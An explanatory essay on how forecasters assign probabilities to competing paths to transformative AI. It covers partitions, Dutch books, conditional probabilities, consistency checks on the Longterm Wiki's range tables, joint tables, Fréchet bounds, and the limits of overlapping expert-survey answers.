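# Assigning probabilities to competing paths to transformative AI

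## What a probability for a path to transformative AI states

AI forecasters assign probabilities to how transformative AI will be built as well as to when it will arrive. Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A forecaster might give a 30% chance that it comes from a new paradigm, meaning here a way of building intelligent systems other than the large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such estimates appear in surveys, blog comments, wiki tables and prediction markets. They matter to anyone choosing which kind of system to prepare for, because safety research on LLMs may carry over badly to systems built on other principles.

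The sentence about the 30% has at least four readings:

1. The new paradigm gets there first. The first system that counts as transformative AI belongs to it.
2. The new paradigm is dominant when transformative AI arrives. Most of the work runs on it, whoever was first.
3. The new paradigm would suffice. If people pursued it hard enough it would lead to transformative AI, even if something else gets there sooner.
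4. The new paradigm contributes something. Some part of the eventual system comes from it.

A hypothetical history shows how these readings differ. In 2033, a system built on a language model becomes the first that can do all the work of human scientists unaided. It designs a successor based on a quite different paradigm, and by 2040, when the economy has visibly changed, the successor does most of the work. Both systems rely on a symbolic theorem prover. Brain emulation would also have worked, but nobody funded it. In this history, language models are the path that "gets there first", while the new paradigm is "dominant". Brain emulation counts only under "would suffice", and the theorem prover counts under "contributes".

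The four probabilities constrain each other only loosely. A path that reaches transformative AI first must have sufficed and contributed, so a forecaster who gives 30% to "first" must give at least 30% to "would suffice" and to "contributes". High probabilities for those two don't require a high probability for "first". She can give a path 80% for "would suffice" and 5% for "first" if she thinks a rival is far ahead.

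Much of the public argument is about whether a given path would be enough to reach transformative AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, says the central disagreement in the field is arguably whether scaling existing deep learning will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Traders in Manifold's play-money prediction market *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* bet on the same kind of claim, and their comments show how much the answer depends on what one may assume. One trader, citing a clause about models that all the world's computing power combined could train and run, asks whether arbitrary training data is allowed too. Another replies that a model fed with the shortest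 recipes for creating an AGI would not itself be an AGI.

A path could be enough to produce transformative AI and still have almost no chance of getting there first. The Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the leading laboratories have no reason to risk a rival approach while language models keep improving with more computing power. An adequate rival could therefore go unused for years.

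### The terms

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave transformative AI two definitions. The rough one is AI that sets off a change in society at least as great as the one that farming or industry brought. The detailed one accepts any of three things:

- AI that could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition;
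- AI that could do, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages in 2016;
- an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is itself the main driver of the transition.

Karnofsky points out that neither definition strictly implies the other. In the invented history, transformative AI arrives in 2033 under the detailed definition and nearer 2040 under the rough one, and a different kind of system is in the lead at each date.

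It is unclear how long such a gap might last. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it starts to measurably affect society. They cite the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives ten years, half the time the personal computer took, as a naive median for the spread of advanced AI, and one paradigm could easily displace another in that time.

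AGI is a narrower target than transformative AI, a term Karnofsky meant to include systems that lack many human abilities but change the world through a few domains. A path's probability can therefore depend on which target is used. In a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Thane Ruthenis puts about 20% on a group of scenarios in which language models scale to a transformative technology, to the Singularity or to the death of everyone, but is surer than ever that they will not scale to AGI. These views are compatible because the targets differ. Other terms are also defined inconsistently. Sarma and colleagues describe "high-level machine intelligence", a common target in surveys, at one point as machines that outperform people at every task and at another as systems that carry out most professions as well as a typical person.

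A path is any route by which people might reach transformative AI. Forecasters describe paths at several levels, the broadest of which is the paradigm, a general approach to building intelligent systems. Paradigms include scaled language models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 (2026); neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules; and brain emulation, which copies a brain's workings in software.

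An architecture is the internal design of a model. Most well-known language models use the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017. Some of IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in 2025, replace most of the transformer layers with state-space layers, which keep a running summary of the text. These hybrids have a different architecture but belong to the same paradigm, because they are still language models.

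A deployment pattern is how people put a model to work. Language models (first GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, later Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the text of Sarma and colleagues' review, while researchers manually steered the cycle of drafting, checking and revision. The same models could do a similar job as a team of agents that pass work to one another, which would be a different deployment pattern. Scaffolding is the code around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. For example, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code lets a Claude model read files, run commands, look at the results and try again.

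One product can have a paradigm, an architecture, a deployment pattern and scaffolding at once, so a list of paths that mixes these levels will count some futures twice.

"Paradigm" is the most ambiguous of these words, because paradigms nest. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* presents their history as a family tree: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer and the LLM in 2017, chatbots in 2022, and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. On this view, the useful question is which common ancestor AGI will share with today's chatbots. The Turing Award laureate Yann LeCun expects that the first AGIs may still come from deep learning, though not from LLMs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else. LeCun's own proposal, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns abstract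 representations of the world from observation and does not predict the next token. If it led to AGI, one forecaster would score it as a new paradigm and another as more deep learning. Manifold's *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?* uses a narrower definition, under which OpenAI's o-series reasoning models are already a separate paradigm. By that count a new paradigm has already arrived, and "30% that it comes from a new paradigm" looks far too low.

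### Partitions, and the bet that cannot win

A partition is a list of possibilities that are exclusive, meaning no two can both be true, and exhaustive, meaning at least one must be true. For example, the Manifold market on the next paradigm divides the release date into seven periods, from early 2025 to "2028 or later". These are exhaustive only if "2028 or later" includes the possibility that the release never happens. At one point the prices were 10, 23, 24, 18, 14, 7 and 5%, which add up to 101%. Rounding can explain the extra 1%.

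Paths are mutually exclusive and exhaustive under "gets there first", provided that the list has a category for unnamed paths and a rule for hybrids. Under "dominant", this depends on how the word is defined. If three paradigms carry 45%, 35% and 20% of the computing power in use when transformative AI arrives, none is dominant in the sense of having more than half. The 45% paradigm is dominant in the sense of having the largest share, but a ranking by revenue or research output might put another on top. Under "would suffice" or "contributes", paths are not mutually exclusive, because several can meet either test at once. Three paths could each have an 80% probability of sufficing, so the probabilities need not sum to 100%.

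The probabilities in a partition must add up to 100%, and the standard argument for this uses bets. Suppose for the moment that transformative AI is certain to arrive, and that a forecaster gives language models a 50% chance of getting there first, neuro-symbolic systems 30%, and anything else 30%. If she thinks 30% is right for neuro-symbolic systems, she should be equally willing to buy or sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if they come first. The same applies to her other two numbers. If a bookmaker sells her all three tickets at these prices, she pays $50 + $30 + $30 = $110. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she gets back $100 and loses $10 whichever path comes first.

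In general, if each ticket pays a stake *S* and her probabilities are *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, buying the whole set brings her *S* × (1 − the sum of the *q*s), which is zero only when the sum is 1. When the sum is less than 1, the bookmaker buys the set from her instead. With a stake of 100, a forecaster whose probabilities are 40%, 20% and 20% sells the set for 80, pays 100 on the winning ticket, and loses 20.

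Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey, and Bruno de Finetti used the word "coherent" for degrees of belief that nobody can exploit in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, betting odds that break the axioms of probability always permit a set of bets with a guaranteed loss to one side. The axioms are that no probability is negative, that a certain truth has probability 1, and that the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the two when A and B exclude each other. In the encyclopedia's simplest example, somebody believes a statement and its denial to degree 0.51 each, and so pays $1.02 for tickets that return exactly $1. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955: odds that obey the axioms permit no such set, given suitable limits on the bets.

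How much the argument proves is disputed. The forecaster loses money only if someone places and settles the bets, and she can decline them. A bookmaker who took the wrong side would guarantee her a gain, which Alan Hájek has used to construct a mock "Czech Book" argument for being incoherent. These objections hardly matter for reading published forecasts, because nobody is going to use the bets to take money from the forecaster. The bets show that 50%, 30% and 30% cannot all be fair prices for outcomes of which exactly one will happen, so at least one number needs to change, but they don't show which. Coherence also doesn't make a forecast good, since 98%, 1% and 1% is coherent but may be foolish.

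A total above 100% is an error only if the listed paths form a partition, which critics of other people's numbers tend not to check. If the forecaster meant that each path "would suffice", two or three of her tickets could pay out at once, and spending 110 for a possible 200 or 300 may be a good bet.

### Percentages that are not probabilities

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) ran a survey with 475 respondents for a report on the future of AI research. Van der Weij reports in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 76% of them thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. This figure is the share of respondents who doubted that scaling would be enough, not a 76% chance that AGI will come from something else.

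The share of people who call an event unlikely is a poor guide to the average probability that the whole group assigns to it. Suppose that "unlikely" covers every probability up to 40%, and that 76% of respondents think it unlikely that scaling suffices while the other 24% put the probability at 40% or higher. The average probability is about 10% if the 76% are all near zero and the rest are at exactly 40%, but about 54% if the 76% are all at 40% and the rest are certain. The share also depends on who answered. According to van der Weij, 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies, and a different mix could have produced a different figure even if nobody's views had changed. The headline of The Decoder's news report, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, correctly gives a share of researchers rather than a probability, but it narrows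 "current approaches" to language models.

A subtler mistake is to confuse probabilities with shares of a market or of use. "Agents 70%, chat 30%" might mean that 70% of the work will go through agents, in a single future where both exist. It might also mean that there is a 70% chance that agents dominate and a 30% chance that chat does, in which case one figure becomes 100% and the other zero once the outcome is known. Shares of spending can also be mistaken for probabilities. Sarma and colleagues treat the big technology firms' investment in AI infrastructure as an implicit forecast, but they concede that a firm may invest because falling behind a competitor would be catastrophic. A company that puts 95% of its research budget into language models doesn't necessarily believe that they have a 95% chance of reaching transformative AI first.

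### The missing condition

The betting example assumed that transformative AI will arrive. Without that assumption, the tickets need a rule for the case where it never does. If the bookmaker refunds them, each price is a conditional probability, the chance of that path given that transformative AI arrives. The forecaster with 50, 30 and 30 then loses 10 if it arrives and gets her money back if it does not, so she still cannot gain. If the tickets lose instead, the prices are unconditional probabilities. The three paths then no longer cover every outcome, so "none" needs its own probability.

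Most published probabilities for paths are conditional, but few come with the condition written down. The condition can be that transformative AI arrives at any time or that it arrives by some date, and the choice changes the probability. The figures below are invented, and all of them are for one forecaster with one consistent set of beliefs.

| Deadline | Language models first | New paradigm first | Another path first | No transformative AI yet | New paradigm's share, given arrival by the deadline |
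|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 20% | 4% | 1% | 75% | 16% |
| 2050 | 30% | 15% | 5% | 50% | 30% |
| 2100 | 36% | 30% | 14% | 20% | 37.5% |

The last column is the new paradigm's probability divided by the probability that transformative AI has arrived by any path: 4/25, 15/50 and 30/80. It more than doubles from the first row to the last because this forecaster expects new paradigms to take longer. She can truthfully report 4%, 15%, 16%, 30% or 37.5% for "transformative AI comes from a new paradigm". The 30% figure is ambiguous because it is both her conditional probability for 2050 and her unconditional probability for 2100.

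Multiplying a conditional probability by the probability of its condition gives an unconditional one. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, at 10% or more. Someone who accepted exactly 10%, and gave a new paradigm a 30% chance of being the path if transformative AI arrived by then, would have an unconditional probability of 3%. This would seem to differ tenfold from a colleague's 30%, but the two may agree if the colleague's figure is conditional. The calculation requires the 30% to apply to the same deadline as the 10%. Someone who gives a new paradigm 30% over the whole century should probably give it less if transformative AI arrives by 2036.

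Some probabilities are conditional on what the path requires. Astral Codex Ten argues that even if AGI needs another shift as big as the LLM or deep learning, there is a 25% chance that somebody will develop it within three to five years. The figure rests on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives a wait that has already lasted *t* years a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) of lasting at least *s* more. The LLM is nine years old, so the chance of waiting at least three more years for a shift as big is 9/(9 + 3) = 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that it comes sooner. Deep learning is sixteen years old, which puts the 25% point a little over five years away. For chain-of-thought reasoning, which is two years old, it is eight months away, so the answer depends heavily on the size of the shift required. The 25% is also only the probability that somebody invents the new paradigm. The probability that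 the new paradigm reaches AGI first is that 25% multiplied by the chance that, once invented, it gets there before language models do. If that chance is 40%, the result is 10%.

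## A 2026 table that mixes deployment patterns with architectures

The Longterm Wiki, a website about AI risk and the long-term future, has a table of "architecture scenarios" for transformative AI. For thirteen entries, it gives a probability range that this form of AI (or of enhanced human intelligence) will be dominant when transformative AI arrives, and two more entries have no number.

| Group | Entry | What it is | Range |
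|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment patterns | Minimal scaffolding | A model in a plain chat window | 5–15% |
| | Light scaffolding | A model with a few tools, such as search | 15–25% |
| | Heavy scaffolding | Agents that plan, remember and divide up work | 25–40% |
| Architectures and designs | Dense transformer | A transformer that uses its whole network at every step | none |
| | Sparse transformer | A transformer that uses part of its network at each step | none |
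| | State-space model | A model that keeps a running summary of the text | 5–15% |
| | World model | A model that predicts how its surroundings will change, and plans with the predictions | 5–15% |
| | Neuro-symbolic system | A neural network combined with explicit rules | 3–10% |
| | Provably safe system | A system with a mathematical proof that it stays within set limits | 1–5% |
| | Something new | An approach that the list does not name | 5–15% |
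| Hardware and biology | Neuromorphic hardware | Chips that imitate neurons | 1–3% |
| | Organoids | Lab-grown clusters of brain cells that compute | under 1% |
| | Brain emulation | A brain's workings copied in software | under 1% |
| | Brain–computer interfaces | People connected directly to machines | under 1% |
| | Genetic enhancement | People with genes selected or edited for intelligence | under 0.5% |

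Ozzie Gooen started the wiki. He runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small non-profit that builds forecasting tools. He had language models write all of the wiki, mostly through Claude Code, at a cost of about $3 to $6 for a basic page and perhaps $10 to $30 for a nicer one. The pages are meant to represent roughly the median view among longtermists, people who think that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Claude also produced many of the numbers, and Gooen warned readers that a percentage without a citation might well be Claude's guess. He called the project early and experimental, and nobody has maintained it since May 2026.

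The ranges are therefore poor evidence about how AI will develop. At best they are a language model's impression of what one community believes. The table is still a useful example, because people write the same kind of list by hand and because simple arithmetic on the ranges shows its main fault.

### Testing whether ranges fit together

A range like 25–40% can be one person's vague estimate, the lowest and highest figures from a group of forecasters, or a pair of betting prices. In the last case, a forecaster who gives this range for heavy scaffolding would pay up to $25 for a ticket that pays $100 if heavy scaffolding is dominant, would sell the same ticket for $40 or more, and would do neither at prices in between.

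On any of these readings, the lower ends of the ranges in a partition must add up to at most 100%, and the upper ends must add up to at least 100%. If the lower ends add up to 110%, even the smallest probabilities the ranges allow total more than 100%, and if the upper ends add up to 90%, even the largest total less. When both conditions hold, at least one set of probabilities fits. You can find one by starting every entry at its lower end and raising the entries one at a time, none above its upper end, until the total reaches 100%.

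Ranges can pass this test and still include values that no coherent forecaster could hold. Suppose three paths have the ranges 10–20%, 20–30% and 30–80%. The lower ends add up to 60% and the upper ends to 130%, so the ranges pass. But the first two paths must total between 30% and 50%, which leaves between 50% and 70% for the third, so the rest of its 30–80% range is impossible.

A stricter test therefore requires that every end point be attainable. For each entry, the upper end plus the other entries' lower ends must total at most 100%, and the lower end plus the other entries' upper ends must total at least 100%. Equivalently, no range may be wider than either 100 − *L* or *U* − 100 points, where *L* is the sum of all the lower ends and *U* the sum of all the upper ends. In the example, these limits are 40 and 30 points, so the range 30–80% fails because it is 50 points wide.

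The wiki's probability ranges for its three deployment patterns fail the basic test. The lower ends add up to 45% (5 + 15 + 25), which is fine, but the upper ends add up to only 80% (15 + 25 + 40). If one of the three patterns has to be dominant, at least 20% of the probability is missing. The totals here are sums of the wiki's ranges, not figures the wiki gives.

Treating the ranges as a summary of opinion with the extremes cut off does little to defend them. If each range leaves out the quarter of forecasters with the highest figure for that pattern, the three ranges together leave out at most three quarters of the forecasters. At least a quarter therefore have figures at or below all three upper ends. Each of these forecasters' figures add up to 100%, so the upper ends must add up to at least 100% too.

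A better defence is that perhaps none of the three patterns will be dominant, meaning that it does more than half of the work. Scaffolding might also be meaningless for some systems, such as brain emulations. In either case, the table is missing a fourth deployment entry, which should have a probability somewhere between 20% and 55%.

The full list does better. If "under 1%" counts as 0–1%, and "under 0.5%" as 0–0.5%, the thirteen ranges add up to 65% at their lower ends and 146.5% at their upper ends. The stricter test therefore allows a range to be up to 35 points wide on one side and 46.5 on the other. The widest range, for heavy scaffolding, is 15 points, so every end point is attainable. The midpoints add up to about 106%, so a reader who took them as her probabilities would need to reduce them slightly.

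Ranges this wide can easily pass both tests. Even a table with 0–100% in every row would pass. The tests can show that a set of ranges is wrong, as they do for the deployment patterns, but not that the entries exclude one another.

### Overlapping entries

The wiki's ranges are coherent only as a single list, which makes sense only if no system fits two entries. Yet the wiki page calls its classifications by deployment pattern and by architecture orthogonal, meaning that any pattern can go with any architecture. For example, a state-space model that works as a team of agents with tools and memory fits both "state-space model" and "heavy scaffolding". If such systems become dominant, two of the thirteen entries will be correct.

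One way to look for overlaps is to take the entries in pairs and try to describe a system that fits both. Thirteen entries make 78 pairs, and a good many of them fail. The overlaps are not confined to scaffolding:

- "Neuromorphic" describes a chip, while "state-space model" describes a network that might run on it.
- "Provably safe" describes a guarantee. Engineers might one day prove it for a neuro-symbolic system or a world model, and some of the proposals for provably safe AI require a world model as one component.
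- Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems, joins a transformer to a symbolic deduction engine, so it is neuro-symbolic and a transformer.
- Meta's image version of LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, a design meant to lead to world models, is built out of transformers.

Brain–computer interfaces and genetic enhancement are ways of making people more capable, so it is hard to see how either could be the dominant form of AI. Their ranges add up to at most 1.5%, so they have little effect on the totals.

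The blanks next to the two kinds of transformer suggest one way the numbers might fit together. Perhaps the scaffolding entries cover only transformers, so that "heavy scaffolding" means "a transformer with heavy scaffolding". The list would then split the probability of transformers among deployment patterns and leave every other architecture undivided. Apart from the overlaps just listed, this partition works, and it gives transformers 45–80% in total.

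It would also make the table easy to misread. Someone who wants to know how likely transformative AI is to consist of heavily scaffolded agents would look up "heavy scaffolding" and find 25–40%. On this reading, that range excludes every heavily scaffolded system with another architecture, so the probability she wants could be much higher.

Alternatively, the table might contain two separate classifications, each of which should add up to 100%. The architecture half could then do so, because its entries with numbers, including the hardware and biology, total between 20% and 66.5%, which leaves between 33.5% and 80% for the transformers without numbers. The deployment half still adds up to at most 80%. The page's use of "orthogonal" supports this reading, while the totals support the other one. Given how the wiki was made, there is probably no fact about which was intended.

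### Joint tables

A forecaster who wants both classifications should give each its own axis. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* builds its scenarios this way. One variable is whether AI-automated research drives rapid growth in capabilities or progress levels off. The other is whether a single dominant actor controls advanced AI or several competitors share it. A scenario can therefore be both fast and centralised. In a single list of "fast", "gradual", "centralised" and "decentralised", the probabilities should add up to 200%, because each pair adds up to 100%.

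Even a grid needs checking before anyone assigns probabilities to it. Two variables with two values each give four combinations, but the Centre for Future Generations describes five core scenarios, each with two endings. Either at least two of the five share a combination, or something other than the two variables separates them.

The joint table below, a grid with a probability in every cell, corrects the wiki's list on the assumption that its scaffolding entries refer to transformers. The numbers in the transformer column are invented, but they and the 10% for state-space models lie within the wiki's ranges. "Anything else" covers the remaining entries: 9% for world models, 6% for neuro-symbolic systems, 3% for provably safe systems, 9% for something new, 2% for neuromorphic hardware and 1% for the four biological entries combined.

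| | Transformer | State-space model | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal scaffolding | 9% | 1.5% | 12% | 22.5% |
| Light scaffolding | 18% | 3% | 9% | 30% |
| Heavy scaffolding | 33% | 5.5% | 9% | 47.5% |
| Total | 60% | 10% | 30% | 100% |

The totals at the edges are called margins. The bottom row divides the probability by architecture, and the right-hand column divides it by deployment pattern. Each margin adds up to 100% and counts each path only once.

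The forecaster first estimates the probability that each architecture will be dominant, then the conditional probability of each deployment pattern given that architecture. She multiplies the two to fill in each cell.

The wiki's figures for transformers are 9%, 18% and 33%, which total 60%, so the conditional probabilities are 15%, 30% and 55%. The table assumes the same division for state-space models, because they are also language models and much of the same scaffolding would work with them. State-space models with heavy scaffolding therefore get 10% × 55% = 5.5%. The table assumes 40%, 30% and 30% for everything else, on the guess that many of these systems would have memory and planning built in and need less code around them.

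Heavy scaffolding now has 47.5%, above the top of the wiki's range. The estimates for transformers haven't changed. The increase comes entirely from the 14.5% for heavily scaffolded systems on other architectures, which the original list counted elsewhere. That 14.5% depends on assumptions, and the total would be 33% if no systems on other architectures used heavy scaffolding and 73% if all of them did.

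It is also easy to reverse a conditional probability by mistake. In this table, the chance of heavy scaffolding given a transformer is 33/60 = 55%, but the chance of a transformer given heavy scaffolding is 33/47.5, or about 69%. Someone who studies the insides of transformers might care about the 60% total at the foot of the first column, whatever the scaffolding, while a researcher interested in how agents hand work to one another might use the 47.5% total at the end of the third row.

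### What the margins leave open

Forecasters often publish a separate probability for each feature but none for combinations of features. Suppose one gives 60% to heavy scaffolding and 70% to transformers. The probability of a heavily scaffolded transformer is then at most 60%, because every such system is heavily scaffolded. It is also at least 30%. The probability of no heavy scaffolding is 40% and the probability of no transformers is 30%, so the probability that at least one is missing can't exceed 70%, which leaves at least 30% for both together.

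If two features have probabilities *a* and *b*, the probability of both lies between *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *a* and *b*. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. The table below shows both limits for probabilities of 60% and 70%, along with the result if the two features are independent.

| | Least overlap | Independent | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
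| Heavy scaffolding and transformer | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| Heavy scaffolding, other architecture | 30% | 18% | 0% |
| Less scaffolding, transformer | 40% | 28% | 10% |
| Less scaffolding, other architecture | 0% | 12% | 30% |
| Chance of heavy scaffolding, given a transformer | 43% | 60% | 86% |
| Chance of heavy scaffolding, given another architecture | 100% | 60% | 0% |

All three columns have the same margins, but they describe forecasters with very different views. Every rival to the transformer needs heavy scaffolding in the column with the least overlap, and none does in the column with the most.

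The overlap is 60% times 70%, or 42%, only if learning the architecture would tell the forecaster nothing about the deployment pattern, and there are reasons to think that it would. Much scaffolding exists to supply things that today's language models lack, such as lasting memory. A new architecture with these built in would need less scaffolding, which would push the overlap above 42%. But state-space models handle long texts with less computation than transformers do. If that made it practical to run large teams of agents for days, heavy scaffolding might be more common with the rival architecture, and the overlap would be below 42%.

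With two features, one extra number is enough to determine every cell. If the forecaster gives heavy scaffolding a 75% chance when the architecture is a transformer, the probability of both is 70% × 75% = 52.5%. The other cells follow by subtraction: 7.5% for heavy scaffolding on another architecture, 17.5% for transformers with less scaffolding, and 22.5% for neither.

Once the margins of a table with *r* rows and *c* columns are fixed, (*r* − 1) × (*c* − 1) cells remain to be chosen, which is four for the three-by-three table above. Three patterns crossed with ten architectures would need eighteen, and few people have enough separate opinions to fill them. Merging the small entries, as the "anything else" column does, is more sensible than making up conditional probabilities for combinations such as lightly scaffolded organoids.

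The bounds become even wider when the margins are ranges. A separate list on the Longterm Wiki gives "transformer dominance" 55–70%. If heavy scaffolding has a 25–40% probability across all architectures, the probability of a heavily scaffolded transformer could be anything from 0% to 40%. It could be 0% because 25% and 55% add up to less than 100%, so the two features need not overlap, and it could reach 40% if all heavily scaffolded systems are transformers. So if the wiki's classifications really are orthogonal, its figures do little to narrow the probability of what is arguably the most familiar possibility, today's kind of model working as an agent.

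### An entry that describes the inventor

The list with "transformer dominance" also has overlapping entries, including hybrids at 15–25% and an "AI-designed paradigm" at 5–10%. "Transformer" and "hybrid" describe how a system works, whereas "AI-designed" describes who invented it. An AI could design a better transformer, a hybrid or something no human has thought of. If an AI designed a hybrid that became dominant, a reader couldn't tell which entry had come true.

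The repair is the same as before. Suppose that transformers have 60%, hybrids 20% and everything else 20%, and treat "designed by an AI" as a separate yes-or-no question. A forecaster might think that an AI will have designed the winning system with a probability of 2% if it is a transformer, 10% if it is a hybrid and 30% if it is anything else. Then the total probability of an AI-designed system is

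(60% × 2%) + (20% × 10%) + (20% × 30%) = 1.2% + 2% + 6% = 9.2%.

This 9.2% is within the wiki's 5–10% and does not reduce the other entries, which already add up to 100%. Putting it in the same list would bring the total to 109.2%, and someone correcting the excess would cut the probability of transformers for no good reason.

The entry "AI-designed paradigm" could also mean a paradigm so unfamiliar that only an AI would find it. That meaning excludes transformers and hybrids, but it puts the entry inside a residual category such as "something new". How much probability that category should get is a separate question.

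"Hybrid" also needs a definition. It could cover a mixture of transformer and state-space layers, a neural network joined to a symbolic program, or both. The first case came up in Manifold's *Will Mamba be the de-facto paradigm for LLMs over transformers by 2025?*, where a trader asked how the market would resolve if the big laboratories combined transformers with Mamba, a state-space model. If hybrids include neuro-symbolic systems, a separate neuro-symbolic entry should cover only what the hybrid entry leaves out.

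That might explain why this list gives neuro-symbolic systems a different range from the 3–10% in the "architecture scenarios" table, since a narrower category can reasonably have a lower probability. But it is just as likely that Claude produced the two ranges on separate occasions and nobody compared them. If two ranges are meant to describe the same event, only values in their overlap are consistent with both.

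A single list can mostly avoid these problems. Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?*, a small market, covers only how far the field will have to move from the transformer. Its four options stood at 7% for transformers that simply scale best, 50% for transformers with breakthroughs added, 5% for another kind of large foundation model and 38% for a paradigm shift, which add up to 100%.

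## Expert surveys in which the answers overlap

Expert surveys have an advantage over the wiki's table because their answers come from people who know the field. But their percentages are hard to turn into probabilities for paths, because respondents could often agree with several answers at once. This problem takes a different form in each of four surveys from between 2012 and 2025.

### Ticking whatever might contribute

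Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a 2012–13 survey about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They invited 549 people and got 170 replies: 72 from attendees of two conferences on AGI, 43 from attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, 29 from the hundred most-cited AI authors and 26 from members of the Greek AI association. They first asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to such a machine, and respondents could tick as many of the seventeen options as they liked.

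| Option | Respondents who ticked it | Share of all ticks |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | 10.1% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | 8.9% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% | 8.9% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | 8.4% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | 7.9% |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | 7.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% | 7.4% |
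| Other methods, currently completely unknown | 32.5% | 6.9% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | 6.1% |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% | 6.1% |
| Other methods, known to at least one investigator | 23.7% | 5.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% | 4.5% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% | 4.4% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% | 3.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% | 2.9% |
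| Robotics | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% | 0.5% |

The middle column adds up to 473.5%, so the average respondent ticked between four and five options. That total makes sense because a tick meant only that an approach might be among the biggest contributors, which is even weaker than saying that it will contribute.

The options are also different kinds of thing. Cognitive science is a discipline, faster hardware is a resource, and brain emulation is a complete route to a thinking machine. Today's language models combine three of the options: neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets. The published percentages don't show how many respondents foresaw that combination. The share who chose all three could be anywhere from 0% to 35.5%. Zero is possible because the three shares add up to only 112.4%, and they would have to exceed 200% to guarantee that someone chose all three.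 Müller and Bostrom put their raw data online, so a reader could count the respondents who did.

Some of the ticks are hard to interpret. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim". The next question was by what year the chance of such a machine would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, with a box for "never". Only two people ticked "never" for 10%, and seven for 50%. So unless they skipped the question, nearly all of the 30 gave a year by which the machine would have a 10% chance of existing, even though they had said that no method would contribute to building it. Perhaps they meant that no single method would be enough.

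The results also depend on who responded. Among the AGI conference attendees, 46% selected whole brain emulation, compared with 0% of the most-cited authors. The attendees supplied 42% of the replies, and without them the overall figure would fall from 29% to about 16%.

Müller and Bostrom gave little weight to these results. They called the options an "eclectic mix" and included the question partly to get people thinking before they gave dates. They found no relevant correlation between the approaches respondents supported and the dates they gave. The ticks are a rough record of which ideas these groups took seriously in 2012–13, and they don't give any path a probability.

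### What overlapping answers can show

Even when answers overlap, their percentages limit how many respondents could have chosen at least one of them. Two options covered methods outside the list: 32.5% of respondents ticked completely unknown methods, and 23.7% ticked methods known to at least one investigator. The share who expected something outside the list to matter is therefore between 32.5%, if everyone in the smaller group also belonged to the larger one, and 56.2%, if nobody ticked both.

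The event that at least one of several things is true is called their union. Its probability is at least the largest of the separate probabilities and at most their sum, or 100% if the sum is greater. With two events, a formula called inclusion-exclusion gives the exact value:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The formula subtracts the overlap because adding the first two terms counts it twice. If 15% of respondents ticked both options, the share who ticked at least one is 32.5 + 23.7 − 15 = 41.2%.

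The same rules apply to one person's probabilities. A forecaster might think that language models have a 60% chance of being enough for AGI and that neuro-symbolic systems have a 50% chance. Her probability that at least one is enough must lie between 60% and 100%. If she also thinks there is a 40% chance that both are enough, her probability for at least one is 60% + 50% − 40% = 70%.

### Why dividing by the total does not work

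The last column of the table divides each percentage by the total, 473.5%, so that the results add up to 100% apart from rounding. The results look like forecast probabilities, with 8.4% for neural networks and 6.1% for brain emulation.

In a hypothetical survey, ten experts all give neural networks a 90% chance of leading to AGI first and brain emulation a 10% chance. When asked what might contribute, they all tick neural networks, brain emulation, faster hardware and large datasets. Every option gets 100%, and dividing by the total of 400% gives each of them 25%. Ten other experts with the opposite view, 10% for neural networks and 90% for brain emulation, would tick the same boxes, so no formula can recover the probabilities from the ticks.

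Dividing by the total number of ticks also gives more weight to people who tick more boxes. Suppose one person ticks only neural networks and another ticks neural networks and nine other options. Neural networks then get two of the eleven ticks, or 18%. If each person instead has one vote, split equally among their ticks, neural networks get the average of 1 and 0.1, or 55%. The second method is fairer to the first person, but it still doesn't produce a probability.

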